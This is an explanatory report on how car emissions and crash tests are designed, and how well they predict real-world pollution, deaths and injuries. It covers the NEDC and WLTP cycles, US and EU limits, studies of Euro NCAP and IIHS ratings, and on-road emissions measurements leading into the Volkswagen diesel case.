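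European regulators designed their cycle artificially instead of recording it from real driving. The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) repeats a simple urban pattern of constant accelerations, steady speeds and stops four times, then adds a faster section that dates from the early 1990s. The car takes 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, which is slower than in normal traffic. Long stretches at constant speed make the cycle easy to drive the same way each time. The NEDC's simple design therefore improved repeatability but reduced construct validity.

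Its replacement came from a United Nations working group that began in November 2007, according to the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019). The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) is the whole test, and its driving cycle is called the WLTC. Five regions supplied driving data: the European Union with Switzerland, the United States, India, Korea and Japan, according to the transport research group ICCT (2013). *Development of the World-wide harmonized Light duty Test Cycle (WLTC)* describes how the cycle's developers combined these recordings with weighting factors based on traffic statistics. They split the recordings into short trips, each from one stop to the next, and selected a set whose speeds and accelerations together resembled the weighted data.

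Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Latest updates (October 2017)* (2017) gives the European switch as September 2017 for new models and September 2018 for all new cars. The figures below are for the version of the WLTC used for most cars. Mean speeds include time stopped within the cycle, but not the ten-minute break in the US test.

| Cycle | Duration | Distance | Mean speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
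| US FTP-75 | 31 min | 17.8 km | 34 km/h | 91 km/h |
| NEDC | 20 min | 11.0 km | 34 km/h | 120 km/h |
| WLTC | 30 min | 23.3 km | 47 km/h | 131 km/h |

Mean speed is a poor guide to how demanding a driving cycle is. The US cycle and the NEDC have the same mean speed, but a car on the US cycle speeds up and slows down far more often.

ICCT argues that a realistic cycle gives an accurate figure and also makes it more likely that improvements in the test carry over to the road, because makers design for the test. That seems right, but no single cycle can be realistic everywhere. A blend of Indian and American driving matches neither country, and UNECE's *GTR No 15* (2021), the UN rule that contains the WLTP, acknowledges that the aim of copying real conditions limits how far countries can share one test. EPA stopped taking an active part in work on the WLTP in 2010 and kept the Los Angeles cycle.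 Since model year 2000, it has added a faster, more aggressive cycle and one with the air conditioning running, which cover some of what the softened 1969 Chevrolet drive left out.

### Road load

On rollers a car meets no wind and carries no weight uphill, so technicians have to tell the dynamometer how hard to resist. They use the road load, the force needed to keep the car at a steady speed v:

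$$F = f_0 + f_1 v + f_2 v^2$$

The constant f₀ comes mostly from the tyres. The middle term covers friction that grows with speed, such as drag in the transmission, and f₂ is mostly air resistance. Technicians find the three values by driving the car fast on a test track, putting it in neutral and timing how quickly it slows. A car of 1,590 kg that takes 8.8 seconds to drop from 105 to 95 km/h is being slowed by a force of about 500 newtons. Repeating this at other speeds gives enough points to fit the curve.

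The maker had some freedom in preparing the car for that track test, especially under the NEDC. It could use tyres with low rolling resistance and up to half their tread worn away, since worn tread flexes less. The dynamometer also simulated mass in steps. Any car between 1,420 and 1,530 kg was tested as if it weighed 1,470 kg, and any car between 1,530 and 1,640 kg as if it weighed 1,590 kg. Removing a few kilograms of optional equipment from a car just over 1,530 kg could therefore cut its simulated mass by 120 kg.

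Here is an illustrative calculation with invented values for one model. Adding up the NEDC's speed schedule second by second, and ignoring the phases when the car slows, gives the energy that the engine has to deliver to the wheels, in kilojoules per kilometre:

$$E \approx 0.84 f_0 + 53 f_1 + 4060 f_2 + 0.11 m$$

with forces in newtons, speeds in km/h and mass m in kilograms.

| Setting | Typical car sold | Car prepared for the test | Energy, typical car | Energy, prepared car |
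|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres, f₀ | 140 | 120 | 118 | 101 |
| Friction, f₁ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 21 | 21 |
| Air drag, f₂ | 0.032 | 0.030 | 130 | 122 |
| Simulated mass, m | 1,590 kg | 1,470 kg | 175 | 162 |
| Total | | | 444 | 406 |

The prepared car needs almost 9% less energy, although the cars on sale are unchanged. The largest saving comes from the tyres. Fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions would fall by somewhat less than 9%, because an engine also burns fuel to overcome its own friction and to idle. NOx emissions might hardly change, since they depend more on the catalyst and the engine's settings. The maker could then declare a carbon dioxide figure below the measured one, as long as the measured figure was no more than 4% above the declared one.

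None of this was cheating, and a maker that declined to do it would have looked worse than its competitors. The WLTP removes much of this leeway. It requires tyres with at least 80% of their tread and uses the car's actual mass instead of mass steps. It also accounts for optional equipment by testing one version of the car with low energy demand and one with high demand, then calculating results for the versions in between. These changes reduce one source of the gap between laboratory and road results, but others remain.

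### How legislators choose a limit

Congress set limits on car emissions directly in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons had to fall by 90% from 1970 levels by model year 1975, and NOx by 90% from 1971 levels by model year 1976. No manufacturer was producing a car that could meet these limits when the law passed.

The size of the cut came from health evidence and some simple arithmetic. Government scientists took the worst pollution readings in cities, allowed for growing traffic and calculated the reduction that would bring those readings down to a level they thought safe:

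$$R = \frac{gC - S}{gC - B}$$

C is the worst reading, g the expected growth, S the safe level and B the natural background. With illustrative values of 50 parts per million for C, 2 for g, 9 for S and 1 for B, the cut is 92%. The formula assumes that pollution in the air falls in proportion to emissions. That is reasonable for carbon monoxide but poor for ozone, the main irritant in smog, which forms when hydrocarbons and NOx react in sunlight. The evidence for the safe levels was also thin. Still, the calculation based the limit on people's health, and cost barely influenced it.

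Cost and feasibility still affected the deadlines. EPA could grant a one-year delay, and did so in 1973 after a court told it to reconsider an earlier refusal. The interim limits were strict enough that most 1975 models had catalytic converters. Congress allowed more time in 1977. Cars met the full hydrocarbon limit in 1980, the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, and the original NOx limit only with the 1994 models.

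Europe tightened its emissions limits in steps, each achievable with technology that carmakers already had or expected to have soon. For diesel cars, the NOx limit fell from 500 mg/km in 2000 to 250 in 2005, 180 in 2009 and 80 in 2014. To prepare the 2000 and 2005 limits, the European Commission worked with the car and oil industries to model air quality in seven cities. The air-quality target was based on health evidence, and the modellers looked for the cheapest mix of cleaner cars, cleaner fuel and other measures that would meet it. The companies gave the Commission data that it could not easily have got elsewhere, but they had an obvious interest in the results.

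European limits partly reflect what is technically feasible. A petrol car may emit 60 mg/km of NOx and a diesel car 80, even though a gram of NOx does the same damage from either engine. Legislators set a higher limit for diesels because their exhaust contains a lot of oxygen, which stops an ordinary three-way catalyst from removing NOx.

The American approach put catalysts on most new cars in 1975, while Europe had no limits that effectively required them on all new petrol cars until 1992. Other things differed too, including the supply of unleaded petrol (lead ruins catalysts), but they probably don't explain the whole 17-year gap. The drawback of the American approach was that everyone came to expect Congress to move the law's deadlines.

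The US law gives EPA a general test for later standards. According to EPA's *Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1* (2026), the agency regulates pollution that it reasonably expects to endanger public health or welfare, and it must allow time for the necessary technology, with appropriate consideration of cost. Technology and cost therefore largely determine how soon a standard takes effect.

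### Limits in 2026

In Europe, Euro 7 applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars and vans from 29 November 2027, according to the European Parliament. A model that already has approval can therefore stay on sale under Euro 6 for another year. The rules for tyres and heavy vehicles apply from 2028.

Euro 7 keeps the Euro 6 limits for exhaust gases from cars and vans. The Commission had proposed stricter limits in 2022, including applying the petrol NOx limit to diesels. EIN Presswire's *Euro 7*, which reproduces the Parliament's statement on the final deal, quotes the lead negotiator on balancing environmental goals with "the vital interests of manufacturers" and keeping small cars affordable. The deal does tighten the particle count by including particles down to 10 nanometres across instead of 23. It also introduces limits on brake dust (3 mg/km for electric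 cars and 7 mg/km for most others) and minimum standards for battery life.

The US limits apply instead to the average of all the cars a maker sells. Under Tier 3, the standard from 2014, the final limit for NOx and organic gases together is 30 mg/mile. Tier 4, adopted in 2024, would halve it to 15 by model year 2032, as Transport Topics (2026) reports. Electric cars count as zero, so a maker with half its sales electric could meet the new limit with petrol cars that still averaged 30. If only a tenth were electric, its petrol cars would have to average about 17.

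EPA uses this dependence on electric sales to justify a delay. In May 2026 it proposed keeping Tier 3 for model years 2027 and 2028 and starting Tier 4 in 2029, because carmakers had planned for more electric cars than they now expect to sell. Unless EPA makes the proposal final, Tier 4 begins to phase in with model year 2027. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026), a campaign group, objects that the proposal would eliminate the limits for two model years rather than merely delay them. Weaker electric sales do make the limit harder to meet, but the changed circumstances EPA cites include 2025 legislation that the administration supported. Filters for soot from petrol engines were also already common in Europe.

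EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) withdrew the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and repealed all federal greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles, including those on carbon dioxide. Manufacturers also no longer have to measure or report these emissions under federal emissions rules, according to J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026).

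Fuel-economy standards remain, but in a weaker form. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) reports that the new rule takes effect on 30 November and sets the fleet average for model year 2031 at 34.9 miles per gallon, down from 49.3 under the previous rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump rolls back fuel economy standards* (2026) reports that California, 20 other states and the District of Columbia have sued. Whatever the courts decide, carmakers face no penalties for missing the standard, because Congress has already abolished them.

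California remains the main exception. Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable* reports that Congress voted in 2025 to block the state's plan to phase out petrol cars by 2035, but California intends to keep enforcing its earlier emissions standards. States using California's standards accounted for 40% of new US car sales in 2022, so carmakers have good reason to keep designing for them.

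## Whether crash ratings predict deaths and injuries on the road

If crash ratings have predictive validity, people in well-rated cars should die less often than people in poorly rated ones in similar crashes. Deaths per registered car are a poor test of this because they also depend on who drives each model. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) reports that, among cars in the United States from model years 1985 to 1987, the Volvo 740/760 had 60 deaths a year per million cars and the Chevrolet Corvette had 520. The two cars attracted different drivers, and it is very unlikely that the Corvette was nearly nine times as dangerous in the same crash.

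Adjusting death rates for the driver's age and sex and the size of the car doesn't fully remove the effect of differences between drivers. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, but after this adjustment the Nova's death rate was 95% of the expected rate and the Corolla's was 70%. The Chevrolet Celebrity's death rate was 76% of the expected rate for the estate, 106% for the four-door saloon and 160% for the two-door version. People who buy estates evidently drive differently from people of the same age and sex who buy two-door cars.

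### Two cars in one collision

Researchers avoid much of this problem by studying pairs of cars that hit each other. In a head-on collision, both drivers are in the same crash on the same road, so how carefully each had been driving hardly affects who survives. Survival depends mostly on how well each car protects its driver, how much each car weighs and how frail each driver is.

Kahane, who worked in NHTSA's evaluation division, used records of fatal head-on collisions to estimate the effects of weight, age and sex. In a typical version of his formula, the chance that driver 1 dies, given that the collision killed at least one of the two drivers, is

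$$P_1 = \frac{\exp(L)}{1+\exp(L)}$$

$$L = 0.616 - 5.427\,(\ln W_1 - \ln W_2) + 0.0531\,(A_1 - A_2) + 0.34\,(F_1 - F_2)$$

W is the weight of each car, A is the driver's age, and F is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. In 100 fatal collisions between 3,000-pound cars driven by 20-year-old men and 2,500-pound cars driven by 50-year-old women, the formula predicts that 9 of the men and 97 of the women die. The total exceeds 100 because some collisions kill both drivers. A car's listed weight often leaves out optional equipment, so Kahane compared the listed weights with the measured weights of cars that NHTSA had bought from dealers.

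He found 396 collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had crash-tested both models, or near-identical ones. In 125 of them, chest acceleration in the test had been above 56 g for one car and 56 g or less for the other.

| Chest reading in the test | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 g or less | 77.6 | 74 | 0.95 |
| Above 56 g | 68.2 | 80 | 1.17 |

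Drivers of the cars with lower chest readings had a 19% lower risk of death (0.95 / 1.17 = 0.81). The raw counts, 74 and 80, show less than half of that difference because the cars with high readings had an advantage in weight or in the age and sex of their drivers.

Kahane picked 56 g because it produced the largest difference in a sample of about that size, and choosing a cut-off this way tends to exaggerate the effect. He also found a reduction when he split the cars by other measurements. It was 14% by head score, 20% by thigh load and 26% by a weighted mix of all the readings, though he had fitted the weights to the same collisions.

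The thigh result is odd because leg injuries alone rarely kill. Kahane could not fully explain it, but he noted that well-designed cars tend to have low readings everywhere. Thigh readings may therefore predict deaths because they reflect how carefully a car was engineered, even though they don't measure the injuries that kill.

The better-scoring cars were also newer, so Kahane repeated the comparison with cars of similar age. In 61 such collisions, drivers of the cars with good composite scores had a 32% lower risk. He did not conclude that NHTSA's ratings had caused the improvement, because the legal requirement for automatic protection was also pushing makers to improve their cars. He also had too few collisions to draw conclusions about any particular model.

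His most important caveat is that cars with exceptionally good scores were not significantly safer than cars with average ones. GAO, which does not run a rating programme, found much the same pattern when it sorted cars into fifths by test score and compared death rates per registered vehicle for belted drivers in frontal crashes. The worst fifth had a significantly higher death rate, and the other four did not differ significantly.

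By Kahane's composite score, poor performers made up 49% of the cars in his sample from model years 1979 to 1982, but only 9% from 1987 to 1991.

### Stars and injuries in Europe

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, compared cars in pairs too, but with Swedish police reports of all kinds of collisions between two cars. They sorted the collisions by who was hurt. If x₁ is the number in which both drivers were injured, x₂ the number in which only the driver of the rated car was, and x₃ the number in which only the other driver was, the relative risk is

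$$R = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{x_1 + x_3}$$

For serious and fatal injuries in three-star cars, the counts were 68, 59 and 140, which gives a relative risk of (68 + 59) ÷ (68 + 140), or 0.61. Those cars were about 150 kg heavier than the cars they hit, which accounts for some of the advantage. After Lie and Tingvall adjusted for weight, the relative risk was 0.89 for two-star cars, 0.75 for three-star cars and 0.70 for four-star cars. A straight line fitted to the results gave a reduction of about 12% per star. When they included minor injuries, the advantage disappeared.

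The four-star result came from only 59 collisions. Lie and Tingvall report a standard error of 0.03, but the counts imply about 0.10 before the weight correction, so the study could not reliably distinguish four-star cars from three-star ones. The gap between those two groups and the lower-rated cars is much harder to attribute to chance. Lie and Tingvall warn against treating the correlation as proof that the stars predict injuries, especially for individual models, since a carmaker that cares about safety will probably do well both in the test and on the road.

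Much more data has accumulated since. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP* (Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues) presented the largest comparison in 2019. *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator* (Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer) reproduces its results, which come from 102,466 Swedish collisions. The figures compare a driver's risk with that of the other car's driver, and the stars rate protection of adult occupants.

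| Injury to the driver | Two stars | Three stars | Four stars | Five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Serious or fatal | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Any | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In the 2019 study, the risk of death was 40% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, plus or minus 16 percentage points. The same group's 2010 study found a 68% lower risk, plus or minus 32 points. The ranges overlap, so the smaller difference in 2019 may only reflect better data. The advantage was much smaller for injuries of all kinds, at 10% in 2010 and about 17% in 2019, which makes sense for a rating based on violent crashes. Permanent impairment, which can follow from injuries that look minor at first, was 42% less common in the five-star cars in 2019.

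Bäumer and colleagues criticise the 2019 analysis for not making full use of the pairing, which can make the effect of the stars look smaller than it is. They also note that five-star and two-star cars collided with different mixes of other cars. Their review also covers German data, where the results are less clear. In one analysis, 12.2% of drivers of two-star cars in injury crashes were killed or seriously hurt, compared with 11.9% for three-star cars and 10.1% for four-star cars. The difference between two and three stars was not significant.

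The American evidence on IIHS's offset test is also uneven. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) found that death rates per registered vehicle were generally lower for models rated good than for models rated poor, but models rated acceptable or marginal did not always fall in between. In head-on crashes between rated cars, the odds of death were 74% lower in the car rated good (confidence interval 28% to 91%). In a broader set of two-vehicle crashes, the odds were 34% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant.

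The 74% is a reduction in odds, and the reduction in risk is smaller. If a driver in the poor car had a 65% chance of dying in a collision that killed somebody, the driver in the good car would have about a 33% chance. That is about half the risk, but the interval is so wide that the true benefit could be modest.

### The case against the frontal test

Carmakers and independent researchers have disputed the link between crash-test results and real deaths and injuries almost from the start. Grush, Marsh and South compared NHTSA's early results with deaths of belted people in frontal crashes in 1983. Models that passed the legal head-injury limit in the 35 mph test had 207 driver deaths per million registered car-years, and models that failed had 217. Rates for individual models ranged from 73 to 341 among those that passed and from 89 to 459 among those that failed. Lavelle in 2001 and Nirula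 and colleagues in 2004 used more detailed accident files and also found that the dummies' readings predicted real injuries poorly.

The most sweeping criticism came in 2024, from a researcher who had once championed the frontal test. He recalculated the readings from 31 tests of small and midsize cars, from model years around 1980 to 2020. By 1990 the driver's average head injury score had fallen 40% and chest acceleration 18%, but neither changed significantly after that. He also looked at belted drivers in frontal crashes, using NHTSA's national samples of crashes severe enough for a car to be towed. The risk of serious or fatal injury was 1.66% in cars from model years 1961 to 1989 and 1.39% in cars from 2010 to 2021. He concluded that fifty model years had brought no meaningful change, and that for the past twenty years carmakers had only tuned belts and air bags to earn stars.

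His explanation is about speed. In the test, the car's speed changes by about 39 mph, including its bounce back off the barrier. Frontal crashes with a change of 35 to 40 mph involve only 0.33% of belted occupants and cause 8.6% of their severe injuries. About half of severe injuries happen in crashes with a change below 26 mph. If engineers stiffen a car for a violent crash, its occupants may stop more abruptly in a mild one, which may injure a frail person.

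To show how gains and losses could cancel out, he compared accident data from 1988–1991 with data from 1994–2015. The risk of severe injury fell from 14.1% to 7.3% in crashes of 35 to 40 mph, but rose to about two and a half times its earlier level between 20 and 30 mph. When he applied the older risks to the later crashes, the number of severe injuries rose by 9,144 at high speeds and fell by 8,959 at low speeds, so the total hardly changed.

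### Do the two sides disagree about the same thing?

Grush and his colleagues used deaths per registered car. As Kahane's comparison of the Volvo and the Corvette shows, differences in drivers and mileage can make one model's death rate several times another's, so a 20% difference in protection is easy to miss. The 1983 result is good evidence that buyers could not use the test to predict a model's death rate, but it is little evidence of which of two cars protects people better in the same crash.

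The 2024 finding of no change is also uncertain. The two risks, 1.66% and 1.39%, have standard errors of 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of more than half to a rise of more than half. The comparison therefore could not detect an improvement as large as Kahane's. It also doesn't adjust for the drivers' ages or the severity of their crashes.

Errors in recording seat belt use distort the figures further. NHTSA compared accident records with data recorders in cars and found that the records overstated belt use, especially among drivers with little or no injury. Counting unhurt, unbelted drivers as belted makes both belts and cars look safer than they are. Investigators began using recorder data to correct the detailed crash samples around 2006, and from 2011 they corrected almost all cases that had it. The older figures therefore probably understate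 the risk by more than the recent ones, which would hide some of the progress.

The calculation in which gains and losses cancel depends heavily on an assumption about crashes below 20 mph. The 1988–1991 data gave no risk for these crashes, so the author assumed the same ratio as between 20 and 30 mph. His totals imply that this assumption accounts for roughly 4,800 of the 8,959 low-speed injuries. Without it, the older cars would come out clearly worse overall.

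Kullgren and colleagues report a very different trend in Sweden, where serious and fatal injuries were 58% less likely in cars launched in 2015–2018 than in cars launched in 1980–1984. But comparing colliding cars in pairs can mislead here, because it measures each driver's risk relative to the other driver's. If makers built stiffer cars that protected their occupants partly by doing more damage to the car they hit, those cars would look safer both because their own drivers were hurt less and because the other drivers were hurt more. The total number of injuries might not fall at all. The method also leaves out single-car crashes into trees and poles.

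Lie and Tingvall looked for the harm in milder crashes that worries the critics. They used differences in weight between colliding cars to estimate risk at different changes of speed, and found no sign that three- and four-star cars did worse at smaller changes. But their method covered only crashes within about 10% of average severity, so it can't rule out harm in much milder ones.

The critics are right that the test imitates a rare crash, but it can still help rank cars. The collisions Kahane studied happened at many speeds and angles, and the test scores still predicted who died. The stronger objection is that once nearly every car does well in the test, further improvements in the score may bring little benefit in other kinds of crashes.

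Neither side is entirely disinterested. Kahane was evaluating his own agency's programme, on the orders of Congress. Lie worked for the Swedish National Road Administration, and European transport ministries help run Euro NCAP. Tingvall was at Monash University in Australia, but he, Lie and Kullgren had earlier written a car safety rating for the Swedish insurer Folksam. The critic who wrote in 2024 declared no conflict of interest, though he had published injury research at General Motors in 1990 and opposes NHTSA's plans for a new dummy and a new brain-injury measure. These ties are a reason to look closely at the methods, and GAO's finding is useful partly because GAO had no programme or product to defend.

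### Cars strengthened on one side

The clearest evidence that carmakers tune designs to a test came from the laboratory of IIHS, a rating body. IIHS introduced its small-overlap test in 2012 and ran it only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. By 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

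*Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small sport utility vehicles that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating for the passenger's side. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the front door's hinges tore off.

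Four of the seven vehicles had a serious imbalance between the driver's and passenger's sides. The RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides once engineers had removed the bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also let the barrier much further in on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker metal only on the driver's side. The other three had similar structures on both sides, and IIHS thought that ordinary variation between tests could explain the small differences in the Tucson and the Honda CR-V. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) also reports higher forces on the outer legs of some passenger dummies than on those of the driver dummies.

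IIHS was partly responsible for this. Its research chief, David Zuby, said it had encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. IIHS also ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car, so a maker selling the same model worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so makers had no similar reason to strengthen the passenger's side for it.

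These results support one version of the complaint about tuning, that carmakers improve what raters test and neglect the rest. The results don't show that drivers got less protection than the ratings implied, or that passengers were worse off than before 2012. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, and buyers couldn't tell from a good rating that it covered only the driver.

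IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017. According to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), the test uses a second dummy and hits the other front corner at the same 40 mph. None of the first midsize cars tested had a structure rated marginal or poor. Their main weakness was that belts and air bags did not protect the passenger's head well enough. These cars were different models from the small sport utility vehicles tested in 2016, so their better result cannot be attributed entirely to makers reacting to the earlier tests.

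### Pedestrians and the five-star fleet

Ratings for pedestrian protection have a more mixed record. An early European project found no significant link between one- or two-star pedestrian ratings and injuries in British, German or French data. But in 2013, Pastor analysed 7,576 German collisions and found that each extra point in Euro NCAP's pedestrian test was associated with a 2.5% relative reduction in the probability that the pedestrian died. *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* (2014) covers about 1,200 injured pedestrians in Sweden. Injuries were 20–56% less common with high-scoring cars than with low-scoring ones, depending on the measure, but the reduction in injuries classed as serious or worse was not statistically significant.

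Bäumer and colleagues tried to measure the effect across Germany. They converted older Euro NCAP results to 2020 conditions, matched them to the country's registered cars and calculated an average safety score for each year from 2014 to 2020. A 1% rise in the overall score was associated with a fall of about 0.7% in the cost of accidents. Roads, drivers and medical care could also have changed over those years, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the comparisons within a single collision.

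They had to convert the results because the average star rating hardly changed, from 4.82 for models tested in 2009 to 4.65 for those tested in 2019. Tougher requirements had roughly offset the improvements in the cars. Of the 437 models tested over those years, 305 had five stars overall and only four had two. Two new cars will usually both have five stars, so Kullgren's comparison of five-star with two-star cars, which uses the separate rating for adult occupants, is most relevant to someone choosing between a new car and an old one.

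## What on-road emissions measurements revealed

Exhaust is easier to study on the road than crash protection, because a car with an engine produces exhaust on every trip, while researchers have to wait for crashes. Over the past few decades, engineers have developed instruments that measure exhaust outside the laboratory, and the readings have often been far from the official figures. For carbon dioxide, the gap widened slowly over about fifteen years. Some diesel cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), and Volkswagen's did so because the company had cheated.

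### Instruments for the road

A portable emissions measurement system, or PEMS, is a small laboratory that travels with the car. A tube carries a sample of exhaust to gas analysers, a meter on the tailpipe measures the flow, and a satellite receiver records speed and position. The mass of a pollutant per kilometre is

$$E = \frac{\rho}{D}\int c(t)\,q(t)\,dt$$

where c is the pollutant's concentration, q the flow of exhaust, ρ the pollutant's density and D the distance. A laboratory bag gives one average for a whole phase of the test, but a PEMS gives a reading every second, so engineers can see whether the pollution came from a hill, a cold engine or a traffic jam. It is slow and expensive work, so most studies cover only a few cars. Traffic and weather also change from one trip to the next, which makes the results less repeatable than laboratory ones.

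Remote sensing needs no equipment on the car. A roadside device shines infrared and ultraviolet light through the exhaust plume behind each passing vehicle, and researchers use the amount of light the gases absorb to calculate the ratio of each pollutant to carbon dioxide. Nearly all the carbon in fuel leaves the exhaust as carbon dioxide, so they can convert this ratio to grams of pollutant per kilogram of fuel. A diesel car that emits 10 grams of NOx per kilogram and burns 50 grams of fuel per kilometre emits 500 mg/km. A camera reads the number plate so that researchers can look up the model. One device can measure thousands of cars a day without the makers' help, which makes the method good for comparing models and generations of cars. It is poor for judging a single car because each reading lasts about half a second and a clean car can look dirty if it is accelerating.

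Since 2021, the EU has required new cars with combustion engines to have on-board meters that record the total fuel burned and distance travelled. Garages and inspection stations read the totals if the owner agrees, and some cars send them to the manufacturer wirelessly. Burning a litre of petrol emits about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, and a litre of diesel about 2.6 kg, so the fuel total gives a car's carbon dioxide emissions. The meters cover millions of cars in every kind of use, but they don't measure NOx, and a lifetime total doesn't show why a car used more fuel than expected.

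### Carbon dioxide under the old and new tests

Before the meters were introduced, the longest record came from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) report in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* that real CO2 emissions exceeded the official figure by 4% for cars new in 2001 and by around 37% for cars new in 2016.

The old European test cycle, the NEDC, was gentle, which can explain a constant gap but not one that grew ninefold. Part of the growth probably came from makers learning to use the test's leeway on tyres, mass and declared values, especially after the carbon dioxide targets the EU adopted in 2009 gave them a stronger reason to. Some fuel-saving technology also helps more in the test than on the road. For example, switching the engine off at a standstill saves a lot of fuel in the test because the cycle has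 many long stops.

The newer test, the WLTP, immediately narrowed the gap. Makers sold cars approved under both tests in 2018, and ICCT puts that year's gap at 33% under the old test and 8% under the new one. The gap then began to widen again, according to two studies that used data from the same website. ICCT (2024) found a gap of 14.1% for cars new in 2022, and Díaz and colleagues later found 11–12% for 2021 to 2023. The exact level evidently depends on how researchers process the logs.

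The on-board meters show a larger gap than the website does, probably because people who log every tank of fuel drive more economically than those who don't. The European Commission published the first official results in *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), which covers cars that were new in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more than their official figure, and diesels 18.1% more. The average petrol car in the data used 7.9 litres of fuel per 100 km instead of the official 6.4.

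Those results covered only 7.2% of the cars registered that year. Two companies, one from Ford and one from Mercedes-Benz, supplied 43% of the data. The cars were also heavier than average, and heavy cars had larger gaps. With more data, Díaz and colleagues calculate a gap of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids. The one-point rise could simply reflect which cars had reported by then.

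The growing gap between official and real emissions makes climate policy look more successful than it is. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new European cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding electric cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by just 1%. The on-board meters didn't exist in 2018, so the estimate of real emissions for that year is less certain than the one for 2023. Even so, almost all of the real improvement seems to have come from people buying electric cars.

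### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge and an engine for when it runs down. Its official emissions depend on the utility factor, the share of distance that regulators assume it will cover on electricity:

$$E_{official} = U \times E_{battery} + (1-U) \times E_{engine}$$

*Smoke screen*, a 2025 report by the campaign group T&E, compares an assumed electric share of driving for plug-in hybrids of 84% with a measured share of 27%. For a hypothetical car that emits nothing on battery power and 150 g/km once the battery is empty, the assumed share gives an official figure of 24 g/km, while the measured share gives 110 g/km. If the engine also burned about 20% more fuel than in the laboratory, as ordinary cars do, the figure would be about 131 g/km.

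The real averages are even higher. The table's 2021 figures come from the Commission, and the later ones come from T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of official data that the European Environment Agency published on 3 September 2026.

| First registered | Official, g/km | On the road, g/km | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 139 | 3.5 |
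| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 4.9 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 6.0 |

T&E emphasises the ratio of on-road to official emissions, which has risen quickly, mostly because the official figure fell by about 40% while emissions on the road hardly changed. Cars with bigger batteries get a higher utility factor whether or not their owners plug them in. According to T&E, plug-in hybrids new in 2024 emitted only 14% less than conventional cars. T&E campaigns for electric cars, but the Commission agrees that drivers charge plug-in hybrids much less than the test assumes.

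The EU adopted lower utility factors in two steps, for 2025 and 2027. Carmakers lobbied against the second. *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* (Potter, 2026) reports that on 28 November 2026 the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. From 2030, regulators would regularly update the factors using road data. Fakti's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* notes that the member states and the European Parliament can still object. The delay is hard to defend on the evidence, since the Commission itself acknowledges in its draft a "significant difference" between the official figures and the real ones.

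### Three diesels in California

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had driven diesel cars with portable analysers and found that they exceeded the European NOx limits by an average of four to seven times. American limits were stricter, and carmakers were selling diesels in the United States that passed. The ICCT decided to test some of these cars on the road. According to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, it wanted to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, so it was hoping to find clean cars.

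ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. It had planned to test near the university and in Florida, but moved the tests to California because it could find suitable cars there. The move gave the team access to the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) labels the cars A, B and C. They were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The Jetta stored its NOx in a trap and had to run the engine on extra fuel regularly to clean it. The Passat and the BMW injected urea into the exhaust to turn NOx into nitrogen and water over a catalyst.

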